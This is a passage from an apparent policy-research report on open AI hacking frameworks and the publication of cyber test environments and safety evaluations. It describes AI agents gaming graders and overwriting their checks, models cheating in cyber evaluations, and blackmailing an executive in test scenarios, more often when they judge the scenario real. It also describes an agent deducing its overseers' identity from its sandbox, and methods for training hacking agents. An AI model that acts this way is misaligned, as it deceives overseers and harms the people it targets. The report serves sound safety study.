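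The most advanced example is a system that Google calls "exploit_agent". Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported it in November, and Otto (2026) explains how it works in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. When a widely used program gets a security patch, the system compares the old and new code, works out what the patch fixed, writes an attack and runs it against sites that have not updated. Google's analysts believe this was the first attack with no human involved at any stage. Its Russian-speaking operators were therefore ahead of most users of the free frameworks, at least in automation.

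Attackers can also adapt an agent that was not built for hacking. IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign* describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who connected DeepSeek's model to Hermes Agent, a general-purpose open-source framework. The campaign tried more than 460 targets, and Unit 42 could confirm three successful attacks, which yielded little. Researchers learned about the campaign because the agent accidentally exposed the attacker's files to the internet.

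This evidence suggests that ARTEX was replaceable, at least for skilled groups, but it is weaker evidence about free tools as a whole. Hermes Agent is free, the group described to Congress had used open-source tools, and the Russian-speaking criminal's platform included 14 conventional scanners, among them free ones such as Nuclei. Attackers could have used another framework if one had never appeared, but many would have had much more work to do if nobody had published any. A single developer can therefore be right that one more release changes little, even when the releases together change a lot.

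It is natural to compare the campaigns and ask whether a specialised framework works better than a general one.

| Campaign | Framework | Targets tried | Confirmed successes | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-speaking attacker, reported July 2026 | Hermes Agent (general-purpose) | Over 460 | 3 | Exploiting a flaw at the target |
| Chinese-speaking attackers, August–September 2026 | Cairn, modified | At least 19 | 10 | Unauthorised access or stolen data |
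| Vapor Panda, October 2026 | ARTEX | Over 200 | 9 | Activity inside the network after a break-in |

Cairn's success rate is about 80 times that of Hermes Agent, but the framework may explain little of the difference. The Cairn attackers chose a short list of targets and had prepared material on at least one, whereas the Hermes attackers tried hundreds. The models, the operators' skill and the definitions of success also differed. ARTEX is a specialised framework like Cairn, but its confirmed success rate is closer to the Hermes campaign's than to Cairn's.

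### The tool or the model?

Free AI frameworks for penetration testing existed for about three years before the attacks of 2026; PentestGPT has been on GitHub since 2023. If frameworks were the main thing attackers lacked, large-scale misuse should have started sooner. The models improved greatly over those years, which probably explains more of the timing. The frameworks improved too. At first, a person had to carry out the steps that PentestGPT suggested.

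Sam Rubin of Unit 42 said in Sabin's article that open-weight models were getting close to the frontier and that their combination with tools such as ARTEX and Cairn was "really hitting organizations hard". In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best downloadable models matched the hacking ability of the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

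The attackers' choices suggest that they care which model they use. In the Cairn campaign, 13 operations used GLM 5.2, eight used DeepSeek V4 Flash and four used the stronger DeepSeek V4 Pro. The attackers kept the framework and appear to have switched to Pro for targets that had resisted Flash. But most ARTEX users whose systems researchers examined preferred the cheap Flash models. An attacker who wants to target hundreds of organisations may get better value from a cheap model in a good framework than from the best model available.

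Google's data on zero-days also suggest that models matter more than free frameworks. Its analysts counted 22 that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. Attackers also began using ARTEX in August, but a free framework built for ordinary penetration testing is unlikely to explain most of the increase. The Cairn agents got in through familiar weaknesses, and finding a new flaw in widely used software is a different skill.

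Laboratory results from Qu and colleagues and from the Cybench team do not establish how much a framework adds to an attacker's skill. Anthropic expects the code around the model to become what separates dangerous attackers from others. If so, capable groups will build their own code and keep it private, and a well-made public framework would be most useful to everyone else.

There may be no single answer to how much is due to the tool. Suppose researchers ran 100 attacks on a practice network under each of four conditions and counted the successes. These numbers are invented:

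| | Plain agent | Free framework |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 5 | 10 |
| Newer model | 20 | 60 |

The framework adds 5 successes with the older model and 40 with the newer one. The newer model adds 15 without the framework and 50 with it. Together they add 55, but there is no single correct way to divide the 55 between them, because each makes the other more useful. Someone deciding whether to release the framework only needs to know how much it adds to the model that attackers will have. With the older model, the release looks almost harmless, but two years later the same code could add eight times as many successes.

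The table would be more realistic with another column for frameworks that the model writes itself. If the newer model scored 55 with its own framework, the release would add 5 successes instead of 40.

### Earlier studies of tools and exploits

In 2020, before AI agents could use attack tools, Paul Litvak of the security company Intezer collected 129 open-source offensive tools and searched malware samples and incident reports for signs of them. He found that criminals and state-backed groups both used such tools widely. But attackers rarely adopted tools that took a deeper understanding to operate, even powerful ones, so Litvak suggested that researchers deliberately make their releases complicated.

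His study shows how popular the tools were, but not what their users would have done without them. Still, the finding about complexity fits Shevlane and Dafoe's idea of a group of attackers who can use a published tool but could not invent it. AI agents may enlarge that group. Difficult commands that once put beginners off are no obstacle if an agent can run the program for them, so complexity probably protects less than it did in 2020.

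Studies of software flaws give better evidence about the effect of publication, because researchers can often tell when a flaw became public. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraș, 2012) examined security data from 11 million computers and identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure. These early attacks lasted 312 days on average. After disclosure, the volume of attacks on the flaws rose by a factor of up to about 100,000. The study covered only flaws that somebody was already exploiting, so the result may not hold for flaws in general. It does show that "attackers already have it" can be true of only a small fraction of attackers.

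*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) uses attack records to make a more direct comparison between flaws that researchers had disclosed to everyone at once and flaws disclosed through more limited channels. Attacks on the fully disclosed flaws came sooner and reached more of the potential targets, but the total volume of attacks was no higher. Full disclosure had brought attacks forward to a time when fewer organisations had protected themselves.

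Attackers also exploit many flaws without waiting for researchers to publish attack code. *Improving Vulnerability Remediation Through Better Exploit Prediction* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2020) examined about 76,000 flaws published between 2009 and 2018. Attackers had exploited 4,183 of them, or 5.5%, and only about half of those had public exploit code. For the other half, attackers must have written, bought or privately shared the code. Where public code did exist, it may still have made attacks easier.

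These studies apply only partly to agent frameworks. A framework can be reused on new flaws, while an exploit targets one flaw and loses most of its value once people install the patch. The studies also date from when turning a patch into an attack took a skilled person. Systems such as exploit_agent can now do that automatically, so publishing an exploit for a patched flaw may help attackers less than it did in 2015. A working exploit could still save them some searching. After the makers of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, patched two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and most did not work.

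### Frameworks and test environments

ARTEX, Cairn, CyberStrikeAI and PentAGI are agent frameworks designed to act on whatever system the user chooses. They have no invented company, simulated network or grader. Their misuse is therefore direct evidence about the risk of publishing an attacking agent, but only indirect evidence about the risk of publishing an environment for testing one. The evidence is more relevant to sandboxes that include a capable agent.

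Misuse of a test environment would also be much harder to detect. Investigators identify a framework from its traffic, from files left on a victim's network or from a control panel the attacker left unprotected. Someone who rehearses on a downloaded cyber range does so on a private machine, and the victim sees only the later attack. A lack of reported cases would therefore be weak evidence that none had happened.

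### Data that would isolate marginal risk

To measure part of the answer, researchers could recruit novices and professionals, give everyone the same model and randomly assign them a plain agent, a free framework or a framework that the model writes for them. All of them would attack the same closed cyber range. The RAND study of novices with chatbots had a similar purpose, but this experiment needs to compare a framework with the next-best alternative rather than with no help. Repeating it with each new generation of models would show whether the gap was growing or closing. The experiment would measure *s* and perhaps *T*, but not how many people would go on to commit crimes.

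Attackers' histories would help with *A*. Security companies often track a group for years, as CrowdStrike has done with Vapor Panda. For every group seen using ARTEX, they could record whether it was active before July 2026, how many organisations it attacked each month and which tools it used before ARTEX. If most users were established groups, ARTEX mainly increased the output of existing attackers. A large share of newcomers would suggest that it created new attackers, although some might be old groups under new names.

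Commercial model providers have another part of the data, because they can often recognise the standard instructions that a framework sends with each request. They could count the accounts that use ARTEX, estimate how many are attacking systems without permission, and see what those accounts did before the release and after the takedown. Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own machines would be missing from these counts.

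Release dates and takedowns can also serve as natural experiments. Analysts could compare the monthly number of attacks of the kind ARTEX automates with the number of attacks it does not help with, such as telephone fraud, before and after July 2026. If both rose together, the framework would be a poor explanation for the increase. Analysts would also have to account for new models that appeared in the same months, and for investigators looking harder for a tool once it is famous. For the takedowns, the most useful figure would be the number of first-time users per week before and after 8 October, because people who already had the code could keep it.

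Estimating the net effect of a release would also require similar figures for defenders. Researchers would have to find out how many of the 1,600 exposed ARTEX panels belonged to people testing their own systems, which flaws those people found, and how many they fixed before an attack.

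## Do open test environments produce knowledge that closed ones do not?

Free attack frameworks have helped criminals reach more targets, so people who want to publish test environments need to show some benefit in return. The main benefit they claim is better knowledge, because outsiders can correct a published test, make discoveries with it and repeat its results. Researchers have done all three, but in several of the best examples they had built the test themselves and would have had access to it even if it had stayed private.

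### Faulty graders

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) audited ten open-source tests of AI agents, chosen from a list of 17 that leading AI companies used or that had won academic prizes. Most cover ordinary work such as programming, but they include Cybench, a cybersecurity test.

The auditors checked each test for *task validity* and *outcome validity*. A test has task validity if all agents with the skill being tested, and no others, can complete the task. It has outcome validity if a pass from the grader means that the agent really succeeded. Seven of the ten tests had problems with task validity and seven with outcome validity. All ten had gaps in their reporting of results, and eight had unacknowledged design weaknesses.

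One example is τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from airline customers. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes, and for these the grader passes any agent that leaves the booking records unchanged. An agent that does nothing would therefore score 38% on the airline tasks, more than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.

| Test | Fault | Effect |
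|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (customer service) | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible tasks | An idle agent scores 38% on airline tasks |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents can overwrite the checks that grade them | A cheating agent could score 100% |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The grader tries too few kinds of input | Success rate about 31 points too high |
| WebArena (using websites) | The grader accepts padded or empty answers | Scores 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
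| OSWorld (using a computer) | Real websites changed after the test came out | One agent's score on browser tasks 28 points too low |

The τ-bench and SWE-Lancer figures show what an idle or dishonest agent could score, not how wrong any published score was. The KernelBench and OSWorld figures measure past error better because they come from real agents' work.

The auditors could have learned little of this from the papers that introduced the tests. Finding the fault in SWE-Lancer required seeing where the software kept its checks and whether an agent could write to them. Measuring the error in KernelBench required re-examining earlier solutions under conditions the grader had left out. A reader might have guessed the problem with τ-bench, since its developers said some tasks were impossible, but would have needed the grader to confirm it.

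The audit included no closed tests, so it does not show that open tests are more accurate. Tests also earn points on the team's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist* for publishing their data and grading code, so a closed test would lose points however good it was. Not all the auditors were outsiders, since two had helped to develop Cybench and four worked at UK AISI.

The team also used the checklist on CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can attack web applications through known flaws. For one type of attack, the grader checked the database's log for a certain command, but the command could appear there without running. This grading error raised scores by 32.5 percentage points. For another type, agents could reach a forbidden server directly instead of tricking the application into contacting it. The team became suspicious because agents kept passing. Closing the shortcut lowered success rates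 by 10%.

But Zhu had helped to build CVE-Bench, and the team made these repairs while the benchmark was still in development. A closed team could have done the same with the checklist. The repairs are therefore better evidence for the checklist, which grew out of work on open tests, than for publishing CVE-Bench. Other developers have since adopted the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies it to a new benchmark and names the lack of a human baseline as the main gap.

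Closed teams also find and admit errors without outside help. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Outsiders know about the problem only because the institute told them, and they cannot rerun its private tests to see how much the cheating affected the scores.

### CyberGym and the AI Cyber Challenge

CyberGym is the clearest case of a test environment that led to new discoveries. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built it by turning 1,507 past flaws in 188 software projects into tasks. The flaws came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds random inputs to open-source programs until something breaks. The agent gets a short description of a flaw and the program's unrepaired code, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. It succeeds if the input crashes the unrepaired version but not the repaired one.

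Some inputs also crashed the repaired versions, causing 759 crashes in all, and 35 of those inputs still crashed the latest version of the program. After removing duplicates, the team had nine previously unreported flaws, which had been present for at least 969 days on average. It also found 18 flaws that the original programmers had only partly repaired. These had made the grader unreliable, so the team replaced those versions with properly repaired ones.

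The team then asked agents to find any flaws they could in 431 projects, without a description to guide them. GPT-5 found 22 new flaws and GPT-4.1 found seven. Four of these were found by both models, so the search added 25 and brought the total to 34. Maintainers had patched ten by the time the team wrote its paper.

CyberGym's developers found all 34, so they would have found them even without releasing it. Openness helped them earlier, because they could build on what others had released. The programs were open source, the agent framework that ran the search was free, and 1,368 of the 1,507 flaws came from ARVO, a collection that other researchers had already packaged for reuse. If those researchers had kept ARVO private, building CyberGym would have taken much more work.

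The release of CyberGym itself added a common measure. The developers of Claude, Kimi and GLM have all reported CyberGym results for their models. Readers can compare these results, though the developers may have used different agent frameworks and amounts of computing.

The AI Cyber Challenge tested whether publishing a tool is enough to get defenders to use it. The American defence research agency DARPA ran this competition from 2023 to 2025 for systems that find and repair software flaws automatically. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), which describes one entry, finalists had to open-source their systems and got support to commercialise them. Those systems are agents, not test environments, but people who publish either have the same problem getting strangers to use their work.

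Seven teams published their systems. In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found all seven "largely unusable outside their original teams", because each depended on cloud infrastructure that disappeared after the competition. They built a framework for running such systems on ordinary machines and moved the winning system, ATLANTIS, onto it. ATLANTIS then found ten previously unknown bugs in eight open-source projects, three of them severe.

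This shows that ATLANTIS can still help defenders, but it doesn't show that many defenders use it. Some of the researchers who moved it had helped build it, so this is not an example of outsiders adopting a free tool. Publishing code gives people permission to use it, but someone still has to make it run on other machines and keep it working. An attacker who downloaded one of the seven systems would have had the same trouble.

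Researchers who study published systems may need more than the code. To work out why some competition entries did better than others, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, used source code and records of the systems' runs, and talked to the organisers and every finalist team.

### Repeating Anthropic's blackmail tests

Anthropic published its workplace scenarios partly so that others could repeat the experiments. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeats two of them. In one, a model can blackmail an executive, and in the other, it can send confidential files to a competitor. The paper tests whether a new way of prompting models to reason about ethics reduces harmful behaviour compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

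The models showed little harmful behaviour for the new method to reduce. Every model refused to leak the files, whichever way it reasoned. In the blackmail scenario, the new method produced more answers that hedged or stopped early, which the authors interpreted as refusals that had run out of space. Before running the experiment, they had said that if no model misbehaved under ordinary reasoning, they would report that the scenarios could not test the method, not that the method had failed.

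The rerun therefore did not reproduce Anthropic's original finding that models from many developers would blackmail, but this does not make the original finding wrong. Newer models may really be safer, their developers may have trained them on these particular stories, or the models may have recognised the stories as tests. The rerun cannot separate these explanations, and its authors conclude that a real test would need "harder, less-public scenarios". Publishing the experiment made it possible to repeat, but may also have made the repeat uninformative.

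A researcher could learn more by changing the details of the scenario. If a model refuses to blackmail the executive in Anthropic's story but blackmails a school head in a rewritten one, it has probably learned only to behave well in the original story. If it refuses in both, and in many other versions, the improvement is more likely to be real. Lynch and colleagues moved toward this kind of testing in 2026, when they extended Anthropic's work to fraud, sabotage and other kinds of harm. The published code helps because a researcher can change one detail and leave everything else alone.

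### Petri and Bloom in other hands

Anthropic's auditing tool Petri generates new scenarios, so it depends less on any single one. One AI model, the auditor, invents a situation and simulates the users and tools in it. A second model, the target, responds without being told that the situation is invented. A third model reads the transcript and scores the target's behaviour. Bloom, a companion tool, measures how often a particular behaviour occurs.

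Outsiders have used Petri in their own work. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) lists several examples, including an independent safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from China, and a study of many kinds of misaligned behaviour. There is much less evidence about what outsiders have done with Bloom.

Outsiders have also tested Petri itself. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) compares ordinary models with copies whose tendency to refuse had been removed, running each test ten times. With combinations of auditor and judge that had proved reliable, a randomly chosen run from an altered model would get a higher Petri score for "concerning" behaviour than one from an ordinary model more than 99% of the time. The aim was to show that at least one of Petri's 38 default scores was trustworthy, not that all of them were. Removing refusals is also a drastic change, so a score that detects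 it could still miss a subtle one.

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) shows how hard small differences are to interpret. The researchers filtered training data in several ways, trained a copy of GPT-4.1 on each version, and ran 1,500 Petri audits on every copy. The average scores, including one for GPT-4.1 without this training, all fell between 2.82 and 3.04 on a scale from 1 to 10. The paper claims only that its filter did better than discarding half the data, not that it did better than leaving the data unfiltered.

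The most serious challenge to Petri came from the developers of a rival tool, ANCHOR. In Petri, the auditor makes up what every tool returns, so no tool call is actually carried out. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes an auditor that instructs real coding agents, which then act in a live environment. Claude Haiku 4.5 got a harm score of 13.0 with Petri and 82.1 with ANCHOR. When ANCHOR's developers gave Petri their own tasks and role-playing instructions, along with a stronger auditor model, the best score was still 12.9.

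ANCHOR's comparison with Petri shows that a low score from Petri can reflect a weak auditor as well as a safe target. Anthropic could have discovered this on its own, but a rival had more reason to look for it and needed Petri's code to run the comparison. However, ANCHOR's developers were comparing their own product with a competitor's, and they had specially trained ANCHOR's auditor. A higher harm score also isn't necessarily more accurate, since ordinary users would seldom push an agent as hard. Even so, of these cases, Petri best supports the claim that openness produces knowledge that a closed team might not.

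### Zero Energy, a closed range

UK AISI started with public capture-the-flag tasks and later built its own cyber ranges. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the public tasks were too simple and unrealistic, and seldom included the monitoring that a real defender would have. The institute's hardest range, Zero Energy, is the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no deliberately planted weakness for agents to find.

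UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

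The institute also disclosed that it had misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outer machines (technical report, quoted in Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The models still had no passwords, but they began much closer to their goal than the designers had intended. In the next version, the institute plans to test starting points outside and inside the network separately.

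The report gives other reasons for caution. OpenAI's usual safeguards against hacking were off. The network had automatic protection but no security staff, and one of Windows' built-in defences was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The company had no cloud services or real users. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the institute thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

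This is much more candid than a closed team has to be. Readers can see which conditions favoured the models and discount the result when applying it to a real company. They can also see that SpecterOps, an American security firm, helped the institute build the range, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. That review evidently did not prevent the router configuration error.

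But readers cannot correct the router and run the test again, so nobody outside the institute can find out how many of the 23 successes depended on the mistake. Outsiders also cannot look for other mistakes, check whether GPT-5.6 Sol would have succeeded with a different agent framework, or try a model from another company. UK AISI expects to test other companies' models itself. CVE-Bench's developers could say how much each fault had inflated the scores because they repaired it and repeated the test. UK AISI could do the same in private, and the planned version with two starting points should partly do this.

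Keeping Zero Energy private also gave the institute knowledge that an open range might not have provided. The models cannot have learned its solution from the internet, because the institute had never published it and these were the first tests on the range. If models had succeeded 23 times on a public range with a published solution, sceptics would reasonably have asked whether the models had already seen the answers.

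### Tests that leak into training

That suspicion is hard to confirm or rule out once a test is public. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public hacking test. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that it scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months. The model could not have read about most of the newer flaws in training, so contamination may explain part of the 61-point difference. But the newer flaws may also be harder, because easy ones tend to be found and fixed first. The two scores do not show how much each factor contributes.

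CyberGym's developers looked for contamination by comparing flaws that became public before and after each model's training data ended.

| Model | Solved, older flaws | Solved, newer flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% of 1,419 | 12.5% of 88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% of 1,365 | 5.6% of 142 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% of 1,394 | 8.0% of 113 |
| o4-mini | 2.4% of 1,365 | 2.8% of 142 |

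None of the differences was statistically significant. Three of the models did slightly better on the newer flaws, which is the opposite of what contamination would produce. GPT-4.1 did worse, solving eight of the newer tasks when its success rate on the older ones would have predicted about 14. That gap could easily be chance, but with so few successes the comparison could also miss a real effect.

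The comparison also tested whether models had benefited from old bug reports and code on the internet, before CyberGym itself was widely available. It cannot show whether later models have trained on CyberGym's tasks or on published solutions to them.

Developers can raise their scores on a public test without copying the answers. If a company reports its CyberGym score whenever it launches a model, it has a reason to train on similar tasks and to adjust its agent until the score goes up. Some of that improvement will carry over to real work and some will not. Training for a safety test can make a model better, for example if it learns from Anthropic's scenarios never to blackmail anyone. But the model may learn only how to behave in those scenarios, and people may take its public score to mean that the whole problem is solved.

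The easiest remedy is a *marker string*, also called a canary, a long random sequence of characters that the publisher puts in every file of the test. AI companies can search their training data for the string and remove any file containing it. Researchers can also ask a trained model to complete the string. If it can, it has probably seen the files, since the string is too long and random to guess.

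A marker string keeps test tasks out of training data only if companies look for it and people who copy the tasks keep it. A blog post that explains how to solve a task will probably omit the string. OpenAI reported in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench, a large public benchmark that carries such a string, had still got into GPT-4's training data. The company then left BIG-bench out of its published results, so checking for contamination kept one misleading score from being published.

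Held-out tasks, like those Andriushchenko and colleagues kept private, are a stronger remedy for contamination if the team picks them at random. A test rebuilt from recent flaws, like the second version of ExploitBench, gives weaker evidence of contamination because its difficulty may also have changed.

Models cannot have seen fresh tasks, but somebody has to keep producing them. That is fairly easy for CyberGym, since OSS-Fuzz finds new flaws all the time, and the team added 139 recent ones to its older collection. It would take a great deal of work for a range like Zero Energy. If each range were lost to contamination as soon as it was published, a team that built one every five months would spend most of its time on replacements.

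### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave well because it realises it is being tested. In one of its original blackmail experiments, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said the situation was a test. What a model writes about its beliefs may not reflect what drives its behaviour, and whatever made Claude write "this is a test" may also have made it cautious. Even so, the difference is large enough to cast doubt on any good result from a scenario that a model might know.

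Publishing a scenario makes it easier for models to recognize, because descriptions of famous scenarios end up in training data along with the news coverage. But secrecy does not prevent recognition. In April 2026 UK AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite the institute's first countermeasures, the agent used clues in the environment, rather than on the internet, to identify the institute by name, infer who one of its human operators was and reconstruct a timeline of some of its research.

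Petri's open code has let outsiders join the effort to make tests harder to recognise. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) proposes giving the auditor more compute for each test and using software from real deployments. The study had to change Petri so that the auditor could no longer return to an earlier point in a conversation and try something else, because each test needed to leave a single transcript to measure. It started from the 181 scenario instructions that come with Petri 2.0, which any AI developer can also read and train on.

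Researchers can also give the auditor outside material as inspiration, to make its scenarios less artificial. *Audit tools of the trade* examines giving the auditor transcripts, and finds that the results can depend on the context it receives. Two teams with the same tool and target could therefore reach different conclusions if they supplied different material. Each would have to publish its material before the other could explain the disagreement, but later models could then learn from it.

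### A comparison that would settle the matter

Nobody has compared open and closed versions of the same test environment, but a team about to publish one could do so fairly cheaply. Before release, the team would pay a panel of outside experts to look for faults under a confidentiality agreement and seal their report. It would then publish the environment, collect the faults the public reported over the following year, and compare the two lists.

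Suppose the panel found 10 faults and the public found 12, including six of the panel's. Publication would have revealed six faults that closed review missed, but would not have revealed the other four that the panel found. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many faults there are. The public found 60% of the panel's faults. If it found the same share of all faults, there are 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20 in total, including four that neither group found. The true number is probably higher, because both groups tend to find the obvious faults, which makes their searches look more thorough than they were.

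To measure how publication affects scores, the team would write twice as many tasks as it needed, publish a random half and run the rest only on its own machines. It would have to test models whose developers could not see or keep the private tasks. If new models did increasingly better on the public half than on the private half, the difference would show how much publication had inflated the public scores. For blackmail tests, the team could write pairs of stories with the same conflict but different people and workplaces, and publish one story from each pair.

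The team would need to test several environments, because a famous benchmark attracts far more reviewers than an obscure one. It would also need to record the panel's hours and cost. If panels regularly found nearly everything that the public found, gaining knowledge would be a weak reason to publish risky environments, though publication might still be worthwhile for people who cannot afford private tests. If the public kept finding serious faults that paid experts had missed, results from closed environments would deserve less trust than they get now.

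UK AISI could start without publishing anything, by letting an independent panel inspect Zero Energy, correct the router and repeat the 23 successful runs.

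## Can a test environment be released without releasing an attack tool?

A team that wants outsiders to check its results has to let them run the test, but it can choose which parts to release. The debate over release is mostly about defenders and attackers, but people who train AI models also download sandboxes. A company, a university or a criminal can use a sandbox to teach a model to hack, and the parts most useful for this are among those that look safest to publish.

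### What each part is good for

| Part | Defender | Model trainer | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated environment | A safe place to run an untrusted agent | Any number of fresh copies for practice | A private place to rehearse |
| Scenario | A weakness or behaviour to check for | A practice task | An idea, and a usable flaw if the flaw is real and unpatched |
| Grader | Scores from before and after a repair | The reward | Instant feedback on a rehearsal, but no help against a real victim |
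| Agent framework | An automatic tester for the defender's own systems | A standard way to run and record attempts | A tool that works on real targets |
| Solutions and transcripts | Proof that the tasks are solvable, and examples of what an attack looks like | Examples to imitate | Attacks to copy |
| Model | The system to test | The model to train, or a teacher for a smaller one | The skill itself |

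Only the framework and the model can act on any target the user names, which is why criminals could use ARTEX without modifying it. A team that publishes only an environment, some invented scenarios and a grader has therefore not published an attack tool in the ordinary sense.

Withholding the framework may achieve little, though, if free alternatives work as well. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (Wang, Guo et al., 2026) tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on the 40 Cybench tasks with three frameworks. The model solved 33 with the benchmark's default agent, 35 with OpenCode, a general coding framework, and 39 with the paper's own framework, which divides an attack into stages and tries several approaches at once. If Cybench's developers had withheld their default agent, a user could have switched to OpenCode and done slightly better. Withholding the specialised framework would have hindered an attacker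 more, but the model solved only four more tasks with it than with OpenCode.

Solutions and transcripts are also hard to withhold, because anyone with the environment, the grader and a capable model can run the tasks and save the runs that pass. This works only for tasks an available model can already solve, but there are more of those every year.

### How a test trains a model

A developer training an agent needs tasks, a place to attempt them, and a way to tell which attempts worked. A sandbox with an automatic grader provides all three. The developer runs many copies of the environment, has a model attempt each task several times, and uses the grader to score the attempts.

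The developer can use the marks in two ways. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the developer keeps the transcripts of successful runs, often from a stronger model called the teacher, and trains a model to imitate them. In *reinforcement learning*, the model trains on its own attempts, which makes the choices in successful runs more likely and those in failed runs less likely.

A common form of reinforcement learning compares each attempt with the others at the same task. If attempt *i* earns a reward *R*ᵢ of 1 for success or 0 for failure, and *R̄* is the average reward for the group, the attempt's weight in training is

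Aᵢ = Rᵢ − R̄

Suppose a model in training tries a task 16 times, scoring 1 for each success and 0 for each failure, and succeeds four times. Its average score is 0.25, and subtracting that from each score gives successes a weight of 0.75 and failures a weight of −0.25. If all 16 attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. A sandbox graded this way can therefore train only models that already succeed sometimes. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into UK AISI's Zero Energy range, so it could not have learned from that range this way. A grader that gives credit for partial progress, as Cybench's smaller questions do, makes a test more informative but also lets weaker models learn from it.

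Correcting a grader can also improve an environment for both testing and training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the technology company Xiaomi, describes training models on tasks like CyberGym's. CyberGym's grader compares what an input does to a program before and after the program is repaired. Xiaomi's researchers objected that this check rejects correct answers when the repair is incomplete, which harms training. They wrote a new check that compares the type and location of the crash with the original bug report. Their check should make a better test as well. Outsiders who correct a published grader, as supporters of openness hope they will, may therefore also make the environment more useful for training.

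A model trained with a poor grader can learn the wrong skill. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,435 attempts by six models at capture-the-flag tasks. Depending on the benchmark, only 62% to 87% of the flags that agents recovered came with evidence of a real exploit. In other cases, for instance, the agent read an exposed flag or remembered it from training. The paper warns that developers train on such runs because the flag is correct, without checking how the agent got it. Since real companies' systems don't contain stray flags, a model trained on these runs might become good at a search that is no use outside the test.

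### CTF-Dojo and what followed

Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, built a large set of capture-the-flag tasks specifically for training. They took 658 challenges from a public teaching archive and used a language model to write the files needed to run them. An expert can take an hour to set up one challenge by hand, whereas their program took half a second on average.

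Two open-weight models solved 274 of the challenges at least once. The team kept at most two successful runs per challenge, which left 486 transcripts, and trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on them. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, improved its average score on three other capture-the-flag benchmarks from 22.0% to 31.9%. Its score on Cybench rose from 5.0% to 17.5%.

The environment made training more efficient, but it was not essential. An earlier project, Cyber-Zero, trained the same model on 9,464 synthetic transcripts written without running any tasks, and reached 33.4%. CTF-Dojo came close to that score with about a twentieth as many examples.

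Zhuo and colleagues also gave models other people's published solutions as hints. This raised the average number of challenges solved from 168 to 217, giving the researchers more successful runs to train on. They acknowledged that their approach lowers the technical barrier to training powerful hacking agents, but argued that open research with thoughtful safeguards was still essential.

Several teams extended the idea in 2026. *CyberForge* (2026) describes training on flaws that its developers had planted in software. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model to gain full control of a Linux machine from an ordinary user's account. They first had it imitate a teacher, then used reinforcement learning.

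| Project | Model trained | Before | After | Best teacher | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 22.0% | 31.9% | 30.3% | Three capture-the-flag benchmarks |
| *CyberForge* | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 58.0% | 72.7% | 74.0% | SEC-bench, a software security benchmark |
| Normann and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion | 40.8% | 93.3% | 99.2% | 12 Linux scenarios |

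In all three projects, the trained model performed close to its teacher's level. Two of the three teachers were open-weight, so an attacker could have downloaded them and skipped the training. The main benefit of training was that a smaller model could do the work. Normann and colleagues estimate that their training cost $121. Their trained model needs about 8 gigabytes and runs on a single consumer graphics card, while the teacher's weights take up about 160 gigabytes. Such a model would be useful both to a hospital that must keep its data on its own machines and to a criminal who wants to hide requests from AI companies.

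The sandbox can also add skill that the teacher lacks. In one *CyberForge* experiment, Gemma 4 was its own teacher, so no skill came from a stronger model, but its score still rose from 58.0% to 64.7%.

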